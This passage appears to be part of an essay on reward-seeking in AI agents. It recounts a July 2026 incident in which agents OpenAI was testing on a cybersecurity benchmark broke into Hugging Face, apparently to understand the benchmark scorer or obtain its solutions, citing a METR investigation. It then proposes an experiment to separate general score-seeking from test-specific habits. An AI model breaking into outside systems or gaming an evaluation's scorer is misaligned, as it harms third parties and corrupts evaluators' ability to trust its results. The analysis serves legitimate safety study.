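In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI could remove non-public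 information from the report, but METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

This behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal than a villain's answer to a question does. The agents took many steps towards a better score, which a stored response to a single cue would not easily produce. An evaluation's score also does not normally change an agent's weights, so an agent that seeks it is continuing a pattern that training may once have rewarded, as the mouse with frozen weights did when it ran. If the agents sought scores wherever they could find them, they would be a counterexample to Turner's expectation that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce systems that mainly seek reward.

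However, the incident does not show that they would. The evaluation set a task and had a program mark the result, as much of a coding agent's training does. The agents may seek a high score only in settings like this and do the work as asked in others. An experimenter could test this by giving such an agent an ordinary office task with a score that plays no visible part and that rises if the job is done badly. Once it learns of the score, an agent that seeks scores everywhere should do the job badly, while one with a habit tied to test environments should do it properly. In a setting that looks like a test but where the agent knows that no score is kept, the habit should persist and the score-seeking should stop.

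The agents' training history could also help settle the question, since it would show whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. METR did not examine it because earlier incidents from training were outside the investigation's scope.
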